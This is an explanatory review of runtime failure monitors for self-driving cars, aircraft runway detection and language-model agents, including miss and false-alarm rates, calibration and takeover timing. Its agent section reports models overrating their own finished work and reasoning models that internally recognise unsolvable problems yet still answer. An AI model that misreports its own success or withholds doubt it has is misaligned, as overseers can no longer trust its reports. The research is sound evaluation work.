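A forecast covers only variables that somebody has listed. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor called SelfOracle for unlisted conditions. It learns what ordinary driving looks like and warns when the camera images no longer match what it learned.

SelfOracle uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a picture into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. The network is trained only on pictures from normal driving, so it rebuilds a familiar sunny road quite accurately but a snowy one badly. SelfOracle uses the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures, called the *reconstruction error*, as its score. Some versions instead predict the current picture from the preceding ones, so a sudden change also raises the error. SelfOracle tracks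 the score over time and warns when it crosses a threshold.

The researchers fit a Gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving alone. They set the threshold where the curve predicts false alarms in, say, one picture in 1,000 or 10,000. Without the curve, they would have to estimate the rate from the few highest errors in the data, and the estimate would be zero for any threshold above the highest. But the curve is least reliable at these high errors, as the single normal distribution was in the satellite example. Even if the curve is right, a monitor that checks ten pictures a second would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour at a rate of one in 10,000, or fewer if the false alarms cluster and each cluster counts as one.

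The researchers used neural networks that steer a car from camera images in a simulator made by Udacity, an online-teaching company. They added darkness, rain, fog and snow, and counted a collision or a departure from the lane as a failure. They didn't mark individual steering commands as wrong, because nobody knows the ideal angle for a new situation and a small error often does no harm.

The preprint *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports that the SelfOracle monitor predicted 77% of the failures in 72 simulations, up to six seconds ahead. The monitor's false alarm rate was 1% in normal conditions, or 3.6 false alarms an hour for a car that checks every ten seconds.

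Certification requires the share of failures that the monitor warns of at least T seconds ahead. For T = 6, that share can't be higher than 77%, because the monitor missed 23% of failures. It is probably a good deal lower, because "up to six seconds" describes only the earliest warnings.

The six seconds also run until the crash, not until the exit from the operating envelope. Stocco and colleagues show the error over four laps of a track. In light rain it rises moderately and the car stops following the centre of the road. In heavy rain at night it crosses the threshold and the car drives off the road. The bad weather has already arrived when the error crosses the threshold, so SelfOracle can warn before the crash only because a car can often keep going for a few seconds in conditions it can't handle.

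Six seconds is less than the ten seconds UN Regulation No. 157 allows for a driver to take over, but it may still be enough for an automatic stop. At 4 m/s², the braking rate in the regulation, a car can stop from 86 km/h in that time.

### The network's own uncertainty

SelfOracle is trained on the same pictures as the network that steers the car but has no access to the network itself, so it can't detect a fault in how the network learned from them. *ThirdEye*, a later monitor from the same line of research, uses the network's *attention maps*, which mark the parts of the picture that most influence the steering. It derives a score from the maps' average, their change over time or their reconstruction error.

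Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, object that attention maps are only a stand-in for the network's uncertainty and are slow to compute. They measure the uncertainty more directly, in two ways:

- A *deep ensemble* consists of several copies of the network, trained on the same data from different random starting points. On a sunny bend, five copies might steer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 degrees. In snow they might steer 2, 9, −4, 6 and −1 degrees. The spread is the score.
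- *Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. It processes each picture several times and switches off a random selection of the network's neurons each time. The spread of the answers is again the score.

A large spread is good evidence that the network's output is unreliable, but a small spread is weaker evidence that the output is correct, because copies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

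The test again used the Udacity simulator, with more than 70 simulations and over 250 failures. Some failures came from bad weather and darkness, and others from *mutation testing*, in which the researchers damage the driving network, for instance to imitate poor training. The uncertainty scores detected 6 to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, mostly several seconds before the failure. Deep ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, and the best method reached an F₃ score of 94%.

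The F₃ score combines two shares. The *recall* R is the share of failures that had a warning, and the *precision* P is the share of warnings that a failure followed. The formula is

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

and gives recall far more weight. A score of 94% could mean that there were no false alarms and the monitor missed 7% of failures. It could equally mean that the monitor missed nothing and 39% of its warnings were false. If the result without false alarms came from the same setting as the 94%, the miss rate was about 7%, a big improvement on SelfOracle's 23%.

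The rule for counting hits matters as much as the formula. In the slides for *ThirdEye*, an alarm counts as a hit if it falls in a detection window just before a failure, and as a false alarm if it falls in a nominal window during ordinary driving. If any alarm in a three-second detection window counts, a warning 0.2 seconds before the failure scores as well as one that leaves three seconds to act. The detection window should therefore end T seconds before the failure, so that later alarms count as misses.

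Precision also depends on the ratio of failure windows to normal windows in the test. A monitor might catch 95% of failures and raise an alarm in 1% of normal windows. If the test has equal numbers of failure and normal windows, 99% of the monitor's warnings are true. On the car in the earlier example, which checks every ten seconds and leaves its operating envelope once in 100 hours, fewer than 0.3% would be true.

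### Judging a monitor by the system's mistakes

A network can interpret unfamiliar pictures correctly and sometimes make mistakes on familiar ones. Guérin and co-authors therefore argued that monitors should be judged by whether they catch the mistakes of the system they protect, not by whether they recognise unfamiliar inputs. Dario and colleagues judged monitors this way in their runway experiment. They tested two monitors in addition to the one that checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, using the same 2,212 pictures.

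One monitor checks for unfamiliar pictures by measuring brightness, colour saturation, randomness and amount of edges. It rejects a picture if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. The other monitor checks the values in the runway-finding network's last layer before the output. It records these values for detections that were correct in training, groups them, and sets a "box" for each group, which is a permitted range for every value. It rejects a detection that falls outside all the boxes.

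The network was wrong on 20% of the pictures. The miss and false alarm rates below are calculated from the published shares:

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Mistakes missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD (position and attitude) | 21% | 77% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 19% | 80% | 19% |
| Inside the network | 11% | 80% | 8% |
| All three together | 41% | 52% | 39% |

The monitor for unfamiliar pictures missed 80% of the mistakes on this test set, hardly better than the 81% it would have missed by rejecting the same share of pictures, 19%, at random. The monitor inside the network did better compared with chance, since random rejection at its rate would have missed 89%. Even together, the three monitors missed half the mistakes and rejected two in five correct answers.

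Dario and colleagues then degraded the pictures with artificial fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. In the heaviest fog, the monitor for unfamiliar pictures caught 96% of the network's mistakes but also rejected 94% of its correct answers. It rejected nearly every foggy picture, although the network still found the runway in 71% of them. With medium or heavy noise, the monitor rejected every picture. This gives a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%, so a report that included only the miss rate could make the monitor look perfect.

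The monitor inside the network had the opposite weakness. In the heaviest fog, it rejected only 13% of the correct answers but caught just 27% of the mistakes. Dario and colleagues suggest that fog disturbs the internal values this monitor relies on, and they recommend filtering out clearly abnormal pictures first.

They also consider a high rejection rate acceptable for abnormal pictures, because such pictures are rare in practice. This is reasonable for an aeroplane that can climb away and try again, but less so for a commuter whose road is foggy every autumn morning. They are stricter about ordinary pictures, and conclude that the monitors reject too many of them for use in safety-critical systems. The experiment doesn't measure lead time, because the monitor judges each picture separately, at the same moment as the network.

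### Takeovers as examples of trouble

A monitor trained only on normal driving has to infer what trouble looks like. A developer could instead train it on examples of trouble. Simulators can supply plenty of crashes, but on real roads the closest equivalent to a crash is usually a *disengagement*, when automated driving ends and a person takes over.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) distinguishes passive disengagements, which the vehicle starts because it has detected a problem, from active ones, which the driver starts when the vehicle has detected nothing. Active disengagements are more valuable for training because they include dangers the existing warning missed. They are also less reliable, because human supervisors intervene unnecessarily and sometimes fail to intervene when they should.

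Interviews with Tesla drivers in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) show how unnecessary takeovers arise. Drivers said they took over because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car with the next manoeuvre. One, waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, pressed the accelerator himself because he didn't want to find out whether the car would manage the turn.

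Such labels can rank the worse monitor first. Suppose that 60 of 100 takeovers were necessary and the other 40 were due to discomfort. Monitor A predicts 90% of the necessary takeovers and 20% of the others, for a total of 62. Monitor B predicts only 60% of the necessary takeovers but 95% of the others, for a total of 74. B scores higher if all takeovers count equally, even though it misses 24 of the necessary ones and A misses only 6.

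One remedy is to work out afterwards why each takeover happened. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving a driving system from its disengagements, searches the recording for unfamiliar states among the surrounding road users. If it finds one, it identifies when the cause arose, such as the moment a pedestrian started to accelerate. In testing, it correctly recognised 92.5% of 2,400 frames from casual disengagements and 94.7% of 600 frames from disengagements that were not due to a failure of the driving policy.

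The first figure rose to 99.7% when the researchers assumed that only objects within 20 metres can cause a disengagement. That assumption may be sensible at a junction in town, but a car travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway would reach a stationary lorry 20 metres ahead in 0.7 seconds, and a good driver will have intervened long before then.

Knowing when the cause first appeared helps developers set a realistic target for the warning's lead time. If a pedestrian starts to run two seconds before the driver brakes, a monitor that relies on visible signs can't give ten seconds' notice, however well it is trained. A developer who demands ten seconds in such cases will get a monitor that warns whenever a pedestrian is near the road.

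### What the vehicle can still do

A car can also leave its operating envelope because something on board has degraded. The monitor should then report which manoeuvres are still possible, since the fallback depends on them. Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) do this with a *capability graph* in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*. In the graph, for instance, following a set speed depends on accelerating, decelerating and estimating the car's own motion, and accelerating depends on the motors, which depend on their electronics.

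The researchers turn the graph into a *Bayesian network*, which calculates the probability of each state of a part or capability from the states of whatever it depends on. The four possible states are good, probably good, probably bad and bad. Experts write a rule for every combination of input states, such as "if the motion estimate is good, braking is probably good and acceleration is bad, then speed control is bad". Three inputs require 64 rules, and five require 1,024.

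The test used recorded data from a real research vehicle on a road with a limit of 50 km/h, with faults added afterwards. A single number between 0 and 100% summarised the belief that a capability was in good condition:

| Situation | Accelerate | Follow speed |
|---|---|---|
| One of four motors fails | 63% | 54% |
| Two motors fail | 37% | below 34% |
| One motor fails, then satellite positioning degrades | 63% | 34% at the lowest |
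| Two motors fail, then positioning degrades | 37% | 27% at the lowest |

The belief that the vehicle could stop safely stayed much higher throughout, because stopping needs no acceleration and the researchers assumed the hydraulic brakes were faultless. They suggest ruling out any manoeuvre with a belief below 50%. The vehicle should stop after either kind of fault.

These percentages mostly restate the experts' opinions. The experts had rated the motors "probably good" with one failure and "probably bad" with two. The formula for the summary number converts complete belief in "probably good" to 66.5% and complete belief in "probably bad" to 33.5%, close to the 63% and 37% in the table. Schubert and colleagues describe the rules as valid only for this scenario and would replace them with measured relationships before anyone relied on the monitor. The monitor also assesses only the present,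 so it gives no lead time when a motor fails without earlier symptoms.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, include the surroundings when they estimate a detector's uncertainty. Their example is a self-parking car that has to detect pedestrians. They start from the hazard, a failure to detect someone, and trace its possible causes in a *fault tree*, a diagram that links causes with "and" and "or". They connect these causes to measurable conditions such as fog, illumination and speed. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network and add the detector's own uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, along with how well the training data cover the conditions. When the car's sensors detect rain, the network updates its estimate of how reliable the detector is.

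This approach lets an inspector trace a warning back to a cause. The researchers propose to refine its limits with *decision trees*, which learn simple rules from simulated runs. Their published example shows why someone should review the learned rules. For a certain range of light and visibility, one rule puts the car outside its ODD above 44 km/h, while another puts it back inside above 57 km/h if the rain isn't too heavy. In such conditions, both rules apply at 60 km/h and contradict each other. The first rule may be missing an upper speed limit, but even then the car would be allowed to drive at 60 km/h and not at 50. The rules probably reflect chance patterns in the simulated data more than any property of the car.

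### Checking the road ahead, and help from outside

A simpler monitor checks whether the car has room to stop. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, developed one for parcel delivery and tried it on a model car and on a full-size vehicle on a test track. It uses the current speed and steering angle to calculate a zone around the vehicle based on the braking path, and checks the zone for obstacles with laser sensors. A second, larger zone adds a constant margin around the first. The monitor also measures how sharp the camera picture is and treats a blurred one as invalid.

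If either check fails, the vehicle brakes. A person in a remote control centre sees the sensor data, can take over the driving, and decides when the vehicle may continue. Because the warning goes to the brakes first, it can come much later than one that a human must act on. At 50 km/h, an extra margin of ten metres gives only 0.7 seconds, which is enough time for a computer to respond but too little for a remote driver.

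The sharpness check does not require a list of possible causes, because fog, a dirty lens and a loose camera can all blur the picture. It does not detect problems that leave the picture sharp, such as low sun on a wet road or lane markings covered by fresh snow.

Roadside equipment could give much more notice than any sensor on the car. If a visibility sensor two kilometres ahead detects fog, a car at 100 km/h has 72 seconds before it reaches the sensor. But if the sensor reports only once a minute and the fog arrives just after a report, the driver may get as little as 12 seconds. Fog that settles between two sensors produces no warning, so the car still needs its own monitor. A test of such a system would have to vary sensor spacing and message delay, since both affect the miss rate.

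### From the simulator to the road

The experiments that measured how many failures a monitor caught are difficult to compare, because they define failure differently:

| Monitor | What counts as a failure | Lead time | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | Simulated car crashes or leaves its lane | Up to 6 s | 23% | 1% in normal driving |
| Best uncertainty score | Same | Several seconds | About 7% if there were no false alarms | None reported for ensembles |
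| Three runway monitors together | Network misplaces the runway | None | 52% | 39% of correct answers |

The driving results look far better than the runway results, partly because the experiments define failure differently. A car leaves the road after several poor steering commands, which gives the monitor many pictures to judge, while the runway monitors have to catch a single wrong answer. The choice of conditions also matters, because snow at night looks nothing like the sunny laps on which the simulated car learned to drive, and it also makes the car crash. In such a test, recognising unfamiliar pictures is nearly the same as predicting failures, whereas most of the runway network's mistakes happened on pictures that looked ordinary.

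Researchers had to choose the weather in each driving experiment, so a miss rate of 7% applies to their mixture of snow, rain, darkness and damaged networks. SelfOracle, ThirdEye and the uncertainty scores all ran in the same simulator. Grewal and colleagues kept it to make the comparison fair, which it is, but the comparison can't show whether all three would do worse elsewhere. Their driving networks only keep a car in its lane, and they compute steering commands directly from images. The researchers leave systems with separate perception and planning modules to future work.

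Choosing the best of many settings can also make a monitor look better than it is. The researchers set the alarm thresholds from normal driving, not from the failures in the test. But Grewal and colleagues also compared many dropout rates, ensemble sizes and confidence levels, and the 94% is the result for the most successful setting. Suppose 20 settings all had a true detection rate of 90%. If each were tested on 250 failures, the best of the 20 would on average appear to detect about 93.5% by luck alone. The real effect is probably smaller, because all settings were tested on the same failures. Testing the chosen setting on new failures would remove it.

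The 250 failures also provide less evidence than 250 independent failures would, because they came from about 70 simulations, and failures within one simulation share the weather and the track. A measured miss rate of 7% would be uncertain by about three percentage points either way if all 250 failures were independent, but by about six points if only the 70 simulations are. In the second case, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 13%.

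The effect of moving from synthetic to real pictures is harder to measure. The runway test set includes real footage from landings, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained their network on synthetic pictures and would have had to adapt it first. A monitor would need adapting too. An autoencoder trained only on a simulator's clean roads may well flag every real road as unfamiliar, so its makers would have to retrain it and set a new threshold on real driving. The 23% and 1% figures would then no longer apply.

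Recordings of human drivers contain real fog, but they don't show where the automated system would have gone wrong. A developer can run the system alongside the driver, without letting it control the car, and compare their steering as long as the two stay close. Once the system would have steered differently, it would have taken the car somewhere else, and the recording has no camera images from there. To find out whether the system would have crashed, the developer has to rebuild the scene, including the fog, in a simulator.

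## Experiments with language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, running commands or editing code, and chooses each step based on the results so far. A general-purpose agent has no written operational design domain (ODD), because its users may ask for almost anything, so an inspector has no boundary to check a warning against. The inspector can instead test whether the agent predicts, before starting a task or partway through, that it will fail. A task that the agent will get wrong then counts as an exit. The miss rate e is the share of failed runs with no warning in time, and f is the share of successful runs that had a warning.

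In some ways agents are easier to study than cars. A researcher can ignore the warning and let the agent finish, to see what happens without a takeover. The researcher can also give the agent the same task ten times, which isn't possible with a driving condition such as a fog bank.

### Calibrated but useless

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success. A warning depends on whether the agent *discriminates*, which means giving higher confidence to tasks it succeeds on than to tasks it fails.

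Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and estimates its chance of success at 60% on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it warns only when its confidence is below 50%, it never warns and misses all 40 failures. With a threshold of 70%, it warns on every task, including the 60 it would have completed. Another agent reports 90% confidence on each of the 60 tasks it completes and 80% on each of the 40 it fails. It is badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 85% catches every failure without a false alarm.

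The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first agent scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the second scores 1. Rescaling easily corrects overconfidence, but *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that rescaling that keeps the ranking leaves the AUROC unchanged.

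A real model comes close to the first agent. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex review its own solutions to 100 software tasks. On average it gave them a 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. A standard rescaling formula cut the average calibration error from 42 percentage points to one, but the AUROC was only 0.58.

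### Predictions before the task

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and co-authors had a model with 52 billion parameters judge its own answers to trivia, arithmetic and coding questions, and trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. Larger models were calibrated on varied multiple-choice questions, though replacing an option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. The experiments used single questions, while an agent's task may take dozens of steps.

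Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family.

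In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. They chose tasks so that each model could do half of them, which meant that accepting everything would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half and made a profit, although its AUROC didn't improve. It had some ability to tell the tasks apart from the start, but this earned it nothing until it began declining contracts. Similarly, a monitor with a good AUROC can be of little use if its threshold is badly set.

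Kaddour and colleagues compared predictions made before the work with reviews of the finished solution:

| Model | Actual success | Average confidence after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models did slightly better when they made their estimates before seeing a solution. With 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance (the 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution anchors the estimate. In one case, the model first estimated 45% because it couldn't look up a technical detail. It raised its estimate to 82% after reviewing a tidy solution, which then failed.

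Newer models still misjudge their finished work, though not all in the same direction. *AgentTime* (2026) compares models' estimates of their own scores on programming tasks with their actual scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. Underrating is safer than overrating, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 can tell its good runs from its bad ones.

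### Warnings partway through

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' predictions improve as the work proceeds. They gave ten models 499 software tasks and asked for a new estimate after every step. Only four models discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which helped at first, but then it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail.

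Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence drifted in the opposite direction and gave an equally poor warning. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run to 17% at three quarters. Its success rate was 27%, so its average confidence must have been about right at some point in between. But confidence fell slightly more on successful runs than on failed ones, and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

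Li and colleagues studied longer searches, in which agents based on five open-weight models looked for answers on the web. Halfway through, the AUROC of stated confidence averaged 0.60, and at 90% of the way it was still below 0.70. At the end it jumped to 0.85. The effect on a warning is clearer in terms of e and f. The last column is an approximation from the published averages and the failure rate of 62%:

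| Point in the run | Warn if confidence is below | Failures missed | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 38% | 48% |
| Halfway | 90% | 4% | 88% |
| End | 80% | 54% | 4% |
| End | 90% | 24% | 17% |

The likely reason is that agents switch to new lines of search, which happened at least once in 87% of runs on one of the three question sets. In one example, the agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. A warning at 55% would have been a false alarm, because the fourth search combined clues that the agent had previously tried separately, and the next page it opened was about the right man.

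Stated confidence worked better on command-line tasks, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through a task. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files, so early mistakes are harder to recover from.

A warning at the end of an agent's run can still come in time. If the agent produces an answer or a draft program, the danger begins when someone relies on it, so a person can check it first. In Li and colleagues' experiments, restarting the agent when its final confidence was low gave more correct answers than making it reconsider midway, for a similar number of steps. But a late warning doesn't help if the agent has already overwritten the only copy of a file.

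### Hard tasks and failing runs

Most of these AUROC figures mix two abilities, recognising a hard task and recognising that a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the easy task a 10% chance of failure, and every run of the hard one 90%, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Its AUROC within either task is only 0.50, because all ten runs get the same prediction.

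A warning given before a run starts can only be expected to recognise hard tasks. A warning given midway should do more than that, but the usual figures can't show whether it does. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model, using large public collections of recorded runs. Monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. In one collection, the score rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.60 after ten.

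They also calculated how good a monitor would have to be for stopping doubtful runs early to save enough computing to solve more tasks. In their main test, it needed a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. That range is based on computing use, so a weaker monitor could be worth having where a failed run does lasting damage.

Failures may be harder to predict in stronger agents. Across 17 models, the within-task score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. Perhaps weak agents fail visibly, by repeating the same error, while strong ones make subtle mistakes in work that looks normal. The models also differ in ways other than strength, so this is only a correlation.

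Some researchers replace the agent's stated confidence with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the language model's internal values as input. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two small models after the first round of a crafting game. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla found in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) that probes beat methods based on the model's output in three programming environments.

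Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues are sceptical. Their own probes averaged 0.51 within a task, and for one of the two models they had enough data to rule out anything above about 0.55. The same internal values almost perfectly identified which software project the agent was working on, so a probe can score well by learning which projects are hard. It is not known whether this explains the crafting-game result, because there is no within-task comparison for that game.

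The training labels are part of the difficulty. *PrefixGuard* (2026) proposes an external monitor that learns from recorded runs, for which often only the final outcome is known. A run that fails at step 40 may have been fine until step 30, but a monitor trained on outcomes alone has to treat all 40 steps as signs of failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead marks the first serious error that the agent never corrected and treats the steps before it as sound. An inspector can also measure a warning's delay from that point.

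### Tasks the agent should decline

Sometimes a model should decline to answer, or *abstain*. For example, it can't calculate a dog's dose of medicine at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The share that the models correctly declined ranged from nearly all to nearly none, depending on the type of question. Making a model larger had almost no effect on this share.

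*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests 17 models as agents, some older and some newer than the GPT-4o generation, on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline the other, so it can't do well by always acting or always refusing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Gemini 3 Flash completed 92% of the tasks it should do but declined only 44% of those it shouldn't. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found the same tendency in robotics, where vision-language models declined only 2.6% of instructions that left it unclear which object the user meant.

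These tests concern flaws in the request. An agent could pass them and still attempt well-posed tasks that it cannot do, so they complement tests of self-prediction but do not replace them.

### Rewards that discourage warnings

An agent may fail to warn because it has no internal signal of the coming failure, or because its training taught it not to mention the problem. The remedies differ, since better training incentives can't make an agent report information it doesn't have.

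The incentive is simple arithmetic. If a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing never loses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common training and grading methods reward guessing in this way, and propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs λ points. With a chance p of being right, answering beats abstaining when

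p > λ / (1 + λ).

*TIAR* (2026) shows that with λ = 1, the model should abstain when its confidence is below 50%. Raising that threshold to 90% requires λ = 9.

The experiments with reasoning models fit this account. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. In a separate series of training checkpoints, abstention dropped after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Instructions describing when to abstain restored some of it, so the models had an ability they weren't using. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

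In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated confidence, which was too high. This is evidence against suppression, because a model with better private estimates could have earned more by declining the contracts it would fail. The weak within-task probes also suggest that models often have little to report early in a long run. Suppression therefore looks like a good explanation for unanswerable questions but a poor one for long tasks. How far it applies to the leading commercial models is hard to judge because their reward functions are undocumented, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes.

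Penalising errors can also make a model abstain too often. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers trained a small model on school arithmetic problems. Initially, 70% of its answers were correct. With a low penalty it kept answering. With the penalty λ at about 9.4, it should have answered whenever its chance of being right exceeded 90%. Instead it became a monitor that almost always warns, abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including all those it had previously solved eight times out of eight. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and favours rewarding correct answers while scoring the model's reported confidence separately, so that the model can express doubt without withholding its answer.

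### A requirement that someone could test

Developers do assess some of this. Anthropic counts calibration among the honesty properties it evaluates in Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the model's documentation. But assessing calibration is different from requiring a miss rate, and the 60%-every-time agent would pass a calibration test. A requirement for a warning could read:

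> On tasks of a stated type, the agent or its monitor warns by step k in at least 90% of the runs that go on to fail and in at most 20% of the runs that succeed.

The two percentages are only examples, but on Li and colleagues' web searches neither threshold would meet them, even at the end of the run. To make such a claim testable, the developer would have to settle several details:

- *What failure means.* *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed. This avoids judging single steps, since many routes can lead to a correct result. It treats a missing estimate as 50%, whereas a safety test should count a missing warning as no warning.
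- *When the warning is due.* Step k has to be a fixed number, and it has to come before any action that the user can't undo. "Halfway" won't do, because nobody knows during a run how long it will be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one monitor scored 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 at a fixed step with a similar amount of evidence.
- *How to ask beforehand.* *Blind Spots* (2026) offers a usable procedure. The model receives only the task instructions and gives five estimates, and the researchers compare their average with its success rate over repeated attempts. They calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because ten runs of one task are weaker evidence than single runs of ten tasks.
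- *What the warning adds.* For a warning midway, the developer should also report the within-task score, along with the result of a predictor that knows only the task. If the two predictors miss equally many failures at the same false alarm rate, the user could have had the warning before the agent started.

The developer also has to choose the threshold using one set of tasks and measure e and f on another. As with the conformal guarantees, the result applies only to new tasks from the same source. This is a severe limit for a general-purpose agent, because users will keep bringing it tasks unlike any in the test.

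## Experiments with drivers: how early a warning must come

A driver who gets a transition demand has only seconds to put down a tablet, look up, understand the traffic and steer. A maker can't calculate how long that takes from data about sensors or brakes. A certificate that specifies a lead time T of ten seconds therefore needs evidence from drivers that ten seconds is enough, because otherwise it guarantees only that the warning will come on time.

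### When the clock stops

Researchers can stop timing a driver's response to a warning when the driver touches the wheel, first steers or brakes on purpose, or is driving as steadily as usual. These moments can be more than half a minute apart.

Drivers touch the wheel almost by reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations. The touch is therefore little evidence that the driver has understood what is happening. The review instead measures takeover time up to the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. UN Regulation No. 157 requires more than a touch but less than a conscious input, since it accepts a hand on the wheel if the driver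 is attentive.

### Five seconds or seven

Many takeover experiments give drivers seven seconds' warning, apparently because of early work such as *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). In that experiment, 32 BMW employees did a visually demanding task on a tablet while a moving simulator drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane. At that moment, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had five seconds before reaching the crash, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without a warning. After exclusions, 28 drivers remained in the automated groups, along with 13 who drove by hand.

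| Average | 5 s warning | 7 s warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Peak acceleration after the warning | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual group with the same time | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds' warning took longer to act than those given five, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. In the five-second group, three drivers made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

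This experiment doesn't show that seven seconds' warning is enough, though people often cite it as evidence that drivers need at least that long. Drivers given seven seconds still had a peak acceleration three times that of people who had been driving all along. The difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups was well within chance, and the groups were tiny, with only five people in one of the manual ones.

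### Forty seconds to settle

The third moment, the return to normal driving, comes much later. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, had drivers use an automated car on a simulated motorway. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. The driver got no advance notice and had to drive for a minute before the automation came back. (The paper's counts don't quite add up, since it reports 46 participants, missing data from 12, and results for 37.)

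Drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because they were looking away, their gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. They steered better when they could expect the handover.

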